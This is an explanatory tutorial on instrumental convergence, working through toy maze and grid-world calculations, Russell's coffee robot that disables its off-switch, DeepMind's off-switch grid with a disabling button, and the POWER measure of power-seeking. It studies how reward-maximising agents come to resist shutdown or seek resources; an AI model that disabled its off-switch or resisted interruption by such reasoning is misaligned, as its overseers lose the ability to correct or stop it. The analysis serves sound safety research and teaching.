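# Instrumental convergence in mazes and grid worlds: building, testing and interpreting toy demonstrations

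## What the illustrations are meant to show

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation, learning about their surroundings and gathering resources. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to predict some of the behavior of a machine whose goals nobody knows in detail. They also illustrate it with simulated robots that move one square at a time across a grid. Such an environment is usually called a grid world, and a maze is a grid world with walls.

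Suppose a robot in a maze is rewarded only for reaching the exit. The maze has a pit between the robot and the exit, a door off the main corridor that the robot has never opened, and a side room with a pair of boots that let the wearer move two squares per step. None of these is part of the reward. But a robot that falls into the pit never reaches the exit, so a good plan avoids it. The door may hide a shortcut, so looking behind it can be worth a few steps. The boots are worth fetching whenever they save more steps than the detour adds. Someone who watched the robot without seeing its code might call it cautious or curious, but the code contains only a number attached to the exit and a procedure for choosing moves that lead there.

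The exit is the robot's *final goal*, the thing an agent pursues for its own sake. In a toy environment that means whatever the reward function pays for. Staying out of the pit is an *instrumental goal*, something the agent pursues only because it helps with a final one. (Many authors write "terminal goal" for final goal, which invites confusion with "terminal state", a different idea defined below.)

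Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an agent values something for itself or as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health. One can find out by changing the circumstances so that the means no longer serves the end. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does this with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot dodges a truck because it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed, but it would accept destruction if that were the surest way to deliver the coffee. The boots in the maze allow the same check. If the exit is one step away and the robot still goes to fetch the boots, either its reward function includes boots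 or it has a bug.

### Two statements of the thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in a conference volume the next year, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

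Omohundro's running example was a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that a robot that is turned off plays no more games, so any plan that ends in shutdown scores very low by the robot's own standard. The robot has a reason to take resources because more computing power would improve its chess. It also has a reason to preserve its goal, because less chess will be played if its later self aims at something else. Omohundro allowed exceptions to goal preservation, since a system might add a desire for retribution to its goals and reveal it to rivals to deter them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the self-protection argument to a single conditional about chess and the off-switch, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

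Later authors usually quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording of the thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that attaining any of several things would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this sentence infers that agents will pursue these things from the claim that they are useful. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that most adults file a tax return, but nobody supposes that they have a drive to do it.

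Bostrom's list has five entries, each with conditions attached:

- Self-preservation helps an agent whose goal reaches into the future and who could still do something about it by being there.
- Goal-content integrity, Bostrom's name for goal preservation, helps because an agent is more likely to serve its present goals later if it still has them.
- Cognitive enhancement, which includes gathering information, helps when better decisions are worth the cost. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own.
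- Better technology helps if the gain exceeds the cost of getting it and learning to use it.
- Resources help in proportion to what the agent can turn them into.

The pit, the door and the boots stand for the first, third and fourth of these. The door is the subtlest. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is how much better an agent does on average when it decides with the information than without it. If nothing behind the door could change the robot's route, the value of looking is exactly zero, and any step taken to look is wasted. Goal preservation has no counterpart in the maze, because no square changes the robot's reward function. A builder who wants to illustrate it has to add a square that does.

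### Why one robot is not enough

A robot that avoids a pit on its way to an exit shows instrumental behaviour. It does not show convergence, which is a claim about many goals. The entry *Instrumental convergence*, on the reference site Arbital, makes this fairly exact. Write $U_k$ for the $k$-th goal on some long list of goals, expressed as a score for outcomes, and $\pi_k$ for the plan that does best by that score:

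$$\pi_k = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi]$$

A feature $X$ of plans (say, "keeps out of the pit") is convergent if $\pi_k$ has it for the great majority of goals. Arbital uses a threshold of 90 per cent, which it describes as arbitrary. The definition does not require the agent to have a component that favours $X$. Similarly, nearly all aeroplane passengers have bought tickets, but this does not imply that they enjoy buying them.

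The definition also requires $X$ to beat the alternatives, whereas arguments of this kind often show only that $X$ would help. A $20,000 flight would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 flight, which leaves more money for everything else the traveller cares about. Even a convergent $X$ will have exceptions. If the reward is moved from the exit to the bottom of the pit, the same planning program sends the robot over the edge.

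### The machinery, in six squares

A robot is on a grid with two rows of three squares. It starts at the left end of the bottom row, and the exit is at the right end of the same row. The square between them has a cracked floor, where the robot has a one in ten chance of falling into a pit, but the top row is safe.

The *states* are the situations the robot can be in, here the six squares and the pit. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, matches the two terms to a board player's "position" and "move". Each action in each state has some probability of leading to each next state. For example, moving right from the start leads to the cracked square with probability 0.9 and to the pit with probability 0.1. For a given action, these probabilities depend only on where the robot is now, not on how it got there. This is the Markov property, which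 gives the *Markov decision process* (MDP) its name. Textbooks write an MDP as $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$, which lists its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor.

The *reward function* in this example gives 1 for entering the exit and 0 for everything else. The pit carries no penalty and matters only because it is a *terminal state*, one that the robot can never leave. The exit is also terminal because the run ends there. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "terminal state" for any final state that ends an episode, which is one run from start to finish. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible expected reward.

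The remaining parameter is the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Here, a reward that arrives on the $n$-th step is worth $\gamma^n$. The direct route takes two steps and works nine times in ten, so it is worth $0.9\gamma^2$. The detour along the top row takes four steps and always works, so it is worth $\gamma^4$. The detour is worth more when $\gamma^2$ is greater than 0.9, or $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.949.

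| Discount factor | Across the crack | Round by the top row | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.882 | 0.961 | Round |
| 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.656 | Across |

Both robots in the table have the same goal and face the same pit, but only the far-sighted one avoids it. A penalty for each step can serve the same purpose as discounting. Several grids in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments from DeepMind, give a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, subtract 1 for each step and don't use discounting. With these values, the detour scores 46 and the direct route averages 43.1, if a fall ends the run.

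People easily confuse reward with *value*, the reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists this mistake first among practical pitfalls. The top left square gives no reward, but with $\gamma$ at 0.99 its value is 0.970, because the exit is three safe steps away. Instrumental goals are states like that one, with high value and no reward of their own.

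A builder can ruin a demonstration by rewarding an instrumental state as if it were a goal. Marklund and colleagues built an MDP with three states, in which the agent must pass through a middle state with a reward of −1 to reach a final state with a large reward $M$. The agent then returns to the start and faces a long wait. If someone gives the middle state a reward of only $M/20$ because it leads to the final state, and $M$ is large and the wait long enough, the best policy is to stay in the middle state for ever, which is the worst possible result under the original reward. Adding a small bonus for picking up the boots to speed up learning is the same mistake, and the builder can then no longer call fetching the boots instrumental.

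### The coffee robot

The best-known toy argument of this kind comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his lecture slides, a robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it cannot do so if it is dead, and that it must therefore disable its off-switch. Russell restated the argument as a Markov decision process (MDP) in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot earns reward only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell wrote that a robot following the optimal policy necessarily presses the button.

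The claim that the robot should disable its off switch, however small the chance that the human will use it, is nearly right, but the six-square grid shows that it ignores the time it takes to press the disabling button. Suppose the coffee is $n$ steps away, the human will switch the robot off on the way with probability $p$, and pressing the button takes one extra step. If the coffee is worth 1 and each step discounts it by a factor of $\gamma$, pressing is worth $\gamma^{n+1}$ and not pressing is worth $(1-p)\gamma^n$, so the robot should press only if $p$ is greater than $1-\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, pressing isn't worthwhile if the chance of being switched off is below 1%. The claim holds for any chance above zero if pressing takes no extra step or if there is no discounting.

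Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, objected on different grounds that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived. This is correct in Russell's MDP, because no reward remains to protect, but it depends on delivery being a definite event that the robot can be sure of. Bostrom had observed that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

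LeCun also thought that no competent engineer would leave out the safeguards. The neuroscientist Tony Zador asked who had decided that disabling the human was optimal, given that humans might retaliate. Russell answered that he had been speaking of the MDP as he defined it. He was right about that MDP, but this does not settle whether the robots people build will resemble the one in it.

The agent must also understand that it can't get coffee while it is switched off, a condition that *No coffee if dead*, a short gloss on Russell's line, states explicitly. A planning program meets this condition automatically because the programmer gives it the full table of transition probabilities, but an agent that learns from experience has to discover the connection itself.

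### Why people build toys

Much of the disagreement between Russell and LeCun was over words like "instinct" and "emotion". To avoid such disputes, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who follows the debate over AI risk, had proposed a toy model of the control problem (how people keep a capable AI system in check) that could be analysed without loaded concepts such as "autonomy", "consciousness" or "intentionality". An MDP suits this purpose because it has states, probabilities and rewards, so people can settle an argument about what the robot will do by comparing two numbers.

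Leike and colleagues had more practical reasons for using small grids, which make the learning problem easy and keep confounding factors out of an experiment. They also proposed the grids as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves in a ten-by-ten room is unlikely to behave well somewhere more complicated. Good behavior in the room, however, proves little. Grids of this size can also understate convergence. In *Toy model*, an essay on convergent goals, Stuart Armstrong finds only mild support for the thesis in the simplest settings and argues that the effect is generally much stronger in richer ones. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses the DeepMind grids, presenting them as text to language models.

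Toy demonstrations are also used for teaching. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM alignment team* offers 75 minutes of talks and exercises on artificial general intelligence. In the first exercise of the accompanying *AGI safety course workbook*, by Shah and Krakovna, students describe an environment, a desired task and a misaligned goal that together demonstrate an instrumental subgoal, with bonus points for an example that runs. The suggested subgoals include staying in operation, gaining resources, preventing changes to the system's goal and tricking humans into thinking that the system is helping them. The model answer is a grid world by Armstrong in which a robot scores a point for each box it pushes into a hole, although its makers want only one box there and have installed a camera as a precaution. The program uses no machine learning. It predicts and scores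 the consequences of every possible plan, then carries out the best one.

One reader of the course announcement proposed a chess tutor that is meant to raise a pupil's rating but whose actual goal is to play as many turns as possible. It prolongs games, which serves that goal directly. It also lets the pupil improve just fast enough not to quit, which is the instrumental behavior. Like the box-pusher, the tutor has a single goal, so it meets the terms of the exercise but does not test convergence.

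Testing convergence takes more work, and the order of the steps matters. The builder first makes an environment where survival, exploration and tools help the agent earn reward, although the reward function includes none of them. The builder then varies the goal by moving the reward around the grid, and counts how often the behaviour persists. Third, the builder can add other agents, which may obstruct the original agent, help it or control its off-switch. In these first three steps, a program can compute the best plan exactly. In the fourth, the agent learns by trial and error instead, and may not arrive at the same behaviour. The builder interprets the results last, because what they mean for real systems depends on how many goals the builder tried and whether the agent found the behaviour itself or received it from a planner.

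## Building a maze where survival, exploration and tools pay

The maze below is a new example, small enough to solve on paper so that readers can check the arithmetic. Its twelve open squares form a ring.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
S  1  2  3  E
```

The robot starts at S, the exit is at E, and # marks a wall. The route along the top row takes eight moves, and the route through the corridor of squares 1, 2 and 3 takes four. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. There are no other rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the top route is worth $0.9^8 = 0.430$. If the corridor were clear, it would be worth $0.9^4 = 0.656$, and the robot would always take it.

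The maze has three versions, with a weak floor, a door, or a pair of boots in the corridor. All three use the same reward function.

### A floor that may give way

Suppose the floor of square 2 collapses with probability $p$ when the robot steps on it. The fall destroys the robot and ends the run, with no reward and no penalty. The corridor is now worth $(1-p) \times 0.656$, and the robot prefers the long way round when

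$$(1-p)\times 0.9^4 < 0.9^8, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344.$$

So this robot accepts a one-in-three chance of destruction to save four moves. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 instead, the threshold falls to $1 - 0.99^4 = 0.039$, and the robot refuses even a one-in-twenty chance. A report that a robot avoided a hazard therefore means little unless it also gives $p$ and $\gamma$.

The threshold can be interpreted as a comparison of two risks. Gao (2021) points out in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that a discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10 per cent chance of never reaching the next state. Under this interpretation, the four extra moves on the long route carry a combined 34.4 per cent risk that the run ends early, so the robot takes that route only if the risk from the floor is higher.

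The same calculation is useful for checking a reward function that somebody else wrote. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) call the break-even probability an "indifference point" and calculate it for published reward functions used to train self-driving cars. The safe option was to leave the car parked, and the gamble was a trip that either succeeds or ends in a crash halfway. Nine reward functions were described in enough detail for the calculation, and none required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The researchers who wrote those functions presumably didn't intend this, and they could have found the problem before training by doing the calculation.

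A hazard also has to make the agent choose between safety and speed. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), a study of learning agents that can ask for advice, uses a nine-by-nine grid with almost the same reward scheme as the worked maze. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and nothing if it steps into a pit or runs out of its 50 moves. One time in ten, a random move replaces the one the agent chose, but if that random move would take the agent into a pit, it stays where it is. An agent that knows this grid can therefore walk safely along the edge of a pit. It will avoid the pits, but it never has to accept a risk to save time, so there is no threshold to find.

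### A door that may be open

Now repair the floor and put a door between squares 1 and 2. The door is open with probability $q$, and the robot can see whether it is open only from square 1. If it is open, the robot walks through and reaches the exit in four moves, having wasted none. If it is shut, the robot steps back and goes round, which makes ten moves in all and is worth $0.9^{10} = 0.349$. Looking pays when

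$$0.656\,q + 0.349\,(1-q) > 0.430,$$

or when $q$ exceeds 0.266. A robot that thinks the door is probably shut, with three chances in ten that it is open, still goes to look.

A successful look gains 0.226, while a wasted one loses 0.082, the difference between going round at once and going round two moves late. The robot looks whenever the gain, weighted by its probability, is larger than the loss.

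The balance shifts if the robot can use what it learns more than once. Suppose it makes $N$ runs through the same maze, the door stays as it was, and each run counts equally, with its own discounting starting afresh. The robot pays for a wasted look only once, but an open door saves it time on every run, so checking on the first run pays when

$$q > \frac{0.082}{0.082 + 0.226N}.$$

The threshold is about 0.035 with ten runs and below 0.004 with a hundred, so a robot that expects to stay in the maze for a long time will check a door that is almost certainly shut. This is the clearest case in the maze of an instrumental goal getting stronger as the agent's horizon grows while its final goal stays the same.

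The control is a door that opens onto a dead end, where looking takes two moves and can't change the route. If a robot goes to look anyway, the builder should check whether the program includes a bonus for visiting new squares, as many learning programs do.

### Boots, and boots that do nothing

In the last version, a wall closes the corridor beyond square 1, and a pair of boots lies on that square. The boots let the robot cover up to two squares in a straight line with each move. Fetching them takes one move in and one move back, and the eight squares round the ring then take four moves. The six-move trip is worth $0.9^6 = 0.531$, against 0.430 without the boots, so the robot fetches them.

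In the control, the boots lie on the same square and look the same to the robot, but they add no speed. Fetching them makes the trip ten moves long, worth 0.349, and the robot leaves them. This control, like placing the exit one step away, detects a robot that fetches boots for some reason other than speed.

Unlike the other two thresholds, the one for boots does not depend on the discount factor. The boots involve no uncertainty, so the robot only has to compare the number of moves with and without them, and any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same answer. Whether the boots shorten the trip does depend on the distance to the exit. If the exit were two squares from the start, fetching the boots would make the trip three moves instead of two. Finding out how often boots shorten the trip therefore requires counting over many possible exits.

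| What is in the corridor | Value of going in | Value of going round | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor that gives way half the time | 0.328 | 0.430 | Goes round |
| Sound floor | 0.656 | 0.430 | Goes in |
| Door that is open half the time | 0.502 | 0.430 | Looks |
| Door onto a dead end | 0.349 | 0.430 | Goes round |
| Boots that double its speed | 0.531 | 0.430 | Fetches them |
| Boots that add no speed | 0.349 | 0.430 | Leaves them |

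The floor, the door and the boots interact when they are in the same maze, which makes the robot's behaviour easy to misread. A robot that started with the boots on would need four moves to go round and two to take the corridor. Because the corridor would save only two moves, the robot would go round whenever $p$ exceeded $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. An observer might conclude that owning a tool makes a robot value its life more, when the boots have only shortened the detour.

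### Checking the maze with a program

Once a maze is too large for hand arithmetic, a builder needs a program, and it is sensible to try the program on the small maze first. Hahsler, in *MDP*, provides annotated code in the language R for a well-known textbook grid of three rows and four columns. The code defines the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the reward function, and a builder can replace each of them. It then finds the best policy by *value iteration*. The program starts by giving every square a value of 0 and repeatedly applies the update

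$$U(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, U(s')\bigr].$$

A square's new value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the square where the robot lands, as expected from its best action. In the worked maze with the corridor closed, the first sweep gives a value to the square above the exit. Each later sweep reaches one square further, and the eighth reaches the start. Hahsler's grid needed 58 sweeps because the robot there slips sideways one time in five and can keep bumping into walls.

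Hahsler also estimated the value of the best policy by averaging over 1,000 simulated runs. The average was 0.737, compared with 0.745 from value iteration. This comparison is a useful check for anyone building a maze, because a large gap usually means that the simulator and the planner use different rules.

Two details are likely to trip up anyone who programs the worked maze. First, Hahsler's code, like much other software, does not discount the reward for the first move, so it will report the value of the long way round as $0.9^7 = 0.478$ instead of 0.430. All the other values rise by the same factor and no threshold moves. Second, the state sometimes includes more than the robot's position. With boots in the maze, the state must also record whether the robot is wearing them. With the door, it must record whether the robot has found the door open, found it shut, or not looked. Without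 this information, the model no longer has the Markov property.

### How a charge for each move reverses the result

Many grid worlds give a reward of −1 for every move instead of discounting. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared this scheme with a reward for reaching the goal in a grid world and noted that both have the same optimal policy there, because a run can end only at the goal. This condition no longer holds in a maze with a pit, where a run can also end.

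If we change the maze with the weak floor so that each move scores −1, and remove the exit prize and discounting, the long way round scores −8. The corridor scores −2 if the robot falls, which happens on its second move, and −4 if it gets across. When $p$ is 0.5, the corridor averages −3, so the robot takes it.

The corridor is shorter, so this choice alone does not prove that the robot is after the pit. The proof is that the corridor's average score, $-4 + 2p$, rises as the floor gets weaker and is highest when destruction is certain. If a wall closed off square 3, so that the corridor led only to the pit, the robot would still go in and stay until the floor collapsed, provided that $p$ was high enough. It would do this because the builder made every move lose points and destruction stops the losses, not because it has an urge to die.

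Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defined death as the point after which an agent observes nothing and does nothing. They proved that, for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and maximises reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as something better than 0 is available. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore makes a self-preserving agent suicidal.

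Adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change what an agent should do, but it can when runs differ in length. Adding $c$ to the reward for each move adds $cn$ to a run of $n$ moves. If all runs have the same length, their ranking by total reward stays the same. Destruction shortens a run, so the constant changes the total reward more in runs that avoid it.

Gao's lecture notes show the full range of behaviour in the textbook grid that Hahsler programmed. The grid has one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Only the reward for entering an ordinary square changes from case to case.

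| Reward per move | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Never risk the bad exit, even at the cost of bumping into walls many times |
| −0.04 | Take the safer route, with a small risk near the bad exit |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and accept the risk |
| Below −1.6284 | From most squares, head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |

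When each move earns a positive reward, the robot survives but also avoids finishing, which an observer could easily mistake for a strong instinct of self-preservation. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, tests for this problem in an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the run. All rewards are 1 in one version and −1 in the other. Both versions are needed to detect an algorithm's built-in bias towards long runs, because the bias helps it in the positive version and hurts it in the negative one.

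The bias also appears in ordinary training. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents to copy demonstrations in several small grid tasks. With rewards that were always positive, the agents failed every task and every run lasted until the time limit. Rewards that were always negative worked best where completing the task was the only way to end a run. In a task with other endings, these rewards taught agents to end runs early, so they succeeded less often.

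### Restoring caution

The simplest repair is to put back the exit prize. If reaching the exit adds $X$ to the robot's score and each move still subtracts 1, the long way round is worth $X - 8$ and the corridor with $p = 0.5$ is worth $0.5X - 3$. The robot therefore goes round when $X$ is above 10. For other values of $p$, the prize has to exceed $2 + 4/p$, so the robot will detour around a rarer danger only if the prize is larger. At $p = 0.1$, for example, the prize has to exceed 42.

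This lets us judge existing reward schemes. With the prize of 50 used in the DeepMind grids, a robot in the worked maze would avoid the weak floor when $p$ is above 0.083. Bista gives code for a grid world with walls but no hazards, where the final move earns a reward of 10 and every other move earns −1. This scheme works well for teaching, but if someone copied it and added a weak floor, the robot would accept up to a 44 per cent chance of destruction to save four moves.

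*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same incentive to end runs early in simulated balancing tasks. It mentions two other remedies, a penalty when the run ends badly and a bonus for every step the agent stays alive. Either can keep a robot out of the pit, but both spoil the demonstration because they reward the robot for surviving, which makes survival part of its final goal.

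The penalty is especially misleading. Every run in the worked maze that finishes ends at either the exit or the pit, so a penalty of 10 for destruction has exactly the same effect on the choice of route as a reward of 10 for the exit. Walling off the exit reveals the difference. In the original discounted maze, every policy is then worth 0, and the robot has no reason to avoid the weak floor. If there is a penalty for falling, the robot still avoids it. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) describes a DeepMind grid with lava that both ends the run and gives a negative reward. The grid was designed to test whether agents cope when the lava moves, and a penalty does not interfere with that test. However, an agent that avoids the lava would provide little evidence of instrumental survival.

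Designers also misjudge the value of a bad ending outside toy mazes. Of the nine reward functions for self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues could score, seven gave a car more reward for driving halfway and crashing than for staying parked.

### Choices to settle before the first run

Five decisions determine most of what a robot in a maze like this will do.

- What ends a run. Destruction that ends the run also ends any charge for time, but a builder can have it trap the robot instead. In the off-switch grid that Leike and colleagues designed, an interrupted agent stays on its square and goes on losing 1 per step until the limit of 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives the scores without an interruption as 42 for the direct route of 8 steps and 38 for a 12-step detour by a button that disables the switch.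 An interrupted run scores −100. The direct route, with its one-in-two chance of interruption, therefore averages −29. A trap of this kind in the worked maze would make the robot avoid the weak floor whenever $p$ exceeded 0.042, with no exit prize at all.

- How the robot pays for time. It has to pay somehow. With no discounting and no charge per move, trips of six, eight and ten moves are all worth 1, so the robot has no reason to fetch the boots and loses nothing by looking behind a useless door. It also avoids the weak floor however small the danger. The discount factor may sit in the agent and not in the environment: Leike and colleagues left their grids undiscounted but trained their agents with a factor of 0.99. An exercise in George Mason University's *Project 3* shows how much these settings control. Students get a grid with a near exit worth 1, a far exit worth 10 and a cliff worth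 −10. By changing only the discount factor, the chance of slipping and the reward per move, they try to produce robots that choose either exit, by the risky path or the safe one, or that never finish.

- Whether the goal recurs. Repetition makes tools more attractive. If the boots lay on square 3, fetching them would stretch a single trip to nine moves, worth 0.387, and the robot would leave them. Over two equally weighted runs, a robot that keeps the boots collects 1.044 against 0.861, so it fetches them. The effect on caution depends on how the runs add up. If the exit sends the robot straight back to the start and discounting continues without a break, the threshold for the weak floor stays at 0.344, because the detour delays all the later rewards as well as the next one. If ten runs count equally and destruction cancels the ones that remain, the threshold on the first run drops to about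 0.041. (Whether a goal can be finished for good also matters once the robot has an off-switch.)

- Whether the robot knows the map. All the thresholds above assume that it knows $p$, $q$ and what the boots do. A robot that has to learn the map may never find the boots, and it faces a special difficulty with hazards. Martin and colleagues showed that their idealised learner grows more confident that its world is safe each time it survives a risk, since the one event that could correct it is its own death. Toy mazes avoid this by restarting the robot after a fall and letting it keep what it has learned, which is a large favour that the builder should mention.

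- Whether the tool itself carries reward. In another of the DeepMind grids, a flask of whisky pays 5 and then makes the agent move mostly at random. An agent that picks it up is collecting a reward, so the grid is no test of tool-seeking, and its designers did not intend it as one. In the worked maze, a bonus of 0.1 for picking up the boots is enough to ruin the control: fetching the useless pair is then worth 0.439, and the robot goes out of its way for boots that do nothing.

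Knox and colleagues recommend that a reward function measure outcomes and leave out advice on how to achieve them. They found that at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed broke this rule. For example, one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

*Potential-based shaping* is a safer way to give hints. It assigns a number $\Phi$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The robot loses on leaving a promising state what it gained by entering, so the hints don't change which policies are best. The method needs care at the end of a run, where $\Phi$ should be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that got stuck stepping back and forth into a square where an earlier run had timed out, because the program had rewarded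 them as if they had reached a true ending there.

A builder should also write these decisions down. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and length of time step. Eight research teams explained how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Doing this in a demonstration of instrumental goals would defeat the purpose, because adjusting the rewards until the robot fetches the boots shows only that some setting makes a robot fetch boots. It is better to calculate the thresholds first, choose values on both sides of each one, and publish the predictions together with the runs.

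## Testing whether the behaviour survives a change of goal

Every calculation in the worked maze used the same goal, an exit at E. To get evidence of convergence, a builder has to keep the maze the same and move the reward. If the robot fetches the boots for nearly every exit the builder tries, someone who did not know its goal could still predict that it would fetch them, which is the kind of prediction that follows from the thesis.

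### Counting exits

For example, a robot is in a straight corridor with the exit between 1 and 10 squares away. Fetching a pair of boots takes two moves, and the robot can then cover up to two squares per move. Reaching an exit $d$ squares away takes $d$ moves without the boots and $2 + d/2$ with them, rounding up when $d$ is odd.

| Squares to the exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
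| Moves without boots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Moves with boots | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The boots shorten the trip to five exits, make no difference for two and lengthen it for three. They help only with distant goals, and they are not convergent in this corridor by Arbital's 90 per cent threshold. They would be convergent in a corridor of 50 squares, because they would shorten the trip to all but the nearest five exits. A builder can get almost any percentage by choosing the length of the corridor, so a percentage means little without the list of goals.

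The two ties need a separate entry in the results. A planner usually breaks a tie through an arbitrary detail of the code, such as the order in which it lists the actions. Simply counting how often the robot picked up the boots could therefore give anything from 50 to 70 per cent.

Counting can also make a hazard look more influential than it is. Consider the ring of twelve squares again, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a floor on square 2 that gives way half the time. The exit is placed in turn on each of the ten squares other than the start and square 2. The robot avoids square 2 all ten times, but for six exits the shortest route doesn't cross it anyway, and for a seventh the two routes are equally long. The danger reverses the robot's preference for only the other three. The remedy is to run the same ten exits with a sound floor and report the difference.

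A count also ignores how much the boots help. Suppose the robot in the corridor has to decide about them before it learns where the exit is. Its trip will average 5.5 moves without the boots and 5.0 with them. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, fetching them is worth 0.597 on average and leaving them 0.586, so it fetches them. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.85, the nearby exits dominate the average and it leaves them. A robot that knows where its exit is makes the same choice at any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Counting the goals for which a move is best can therefore favour a different move than averaging each move's value over all goals.

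### POWER

The standard formal measure answers the question about averages. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, the best an agent can do from state $s$ under a reward function $R$ is the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$. They averaged this over reward functions and made two corrections:

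$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

Rewards work differently here than in the worked maze. Each state has its own reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there, including the starting step. The run never ends.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}$ stands for the average over reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is under $\mathcal{D}$. The agent follows the best policy for each reward function, so POWER does not measure how well a single policy serves all goals.

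Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting step. The agent had no control over where it started, so a lucky start shouldn't count as power. If the agent stays in $s$ or comes back later, the reward for those later steps still counts.

The factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes POWER a weighted average of future rewards, so it stays within their range. Without the factor, those rewards have weights of $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$, $\gamma^3$ and so on, whose sum, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying by the factor makes the weights add up to 1.

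Turner and colleagues worked out three cases in which each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

- At a terminal state the agent has no choice. It collects one random number for ever, so its POWER is 1/2.
- At a state with two lasting options, the agent can stay for ever or move next door and stay there for ever. It picks the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.
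- At a state in between, the agent can stay for ever, but if it steps next door it has to come straight back. On the first, third and fifth steps, and so on, it gets the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the steps between, it is always in the original state, which averages 1/2. The two sets of steps have weights $1/(1+\gamma)$ and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, so POWER is

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma},$$

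which is 0.588 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

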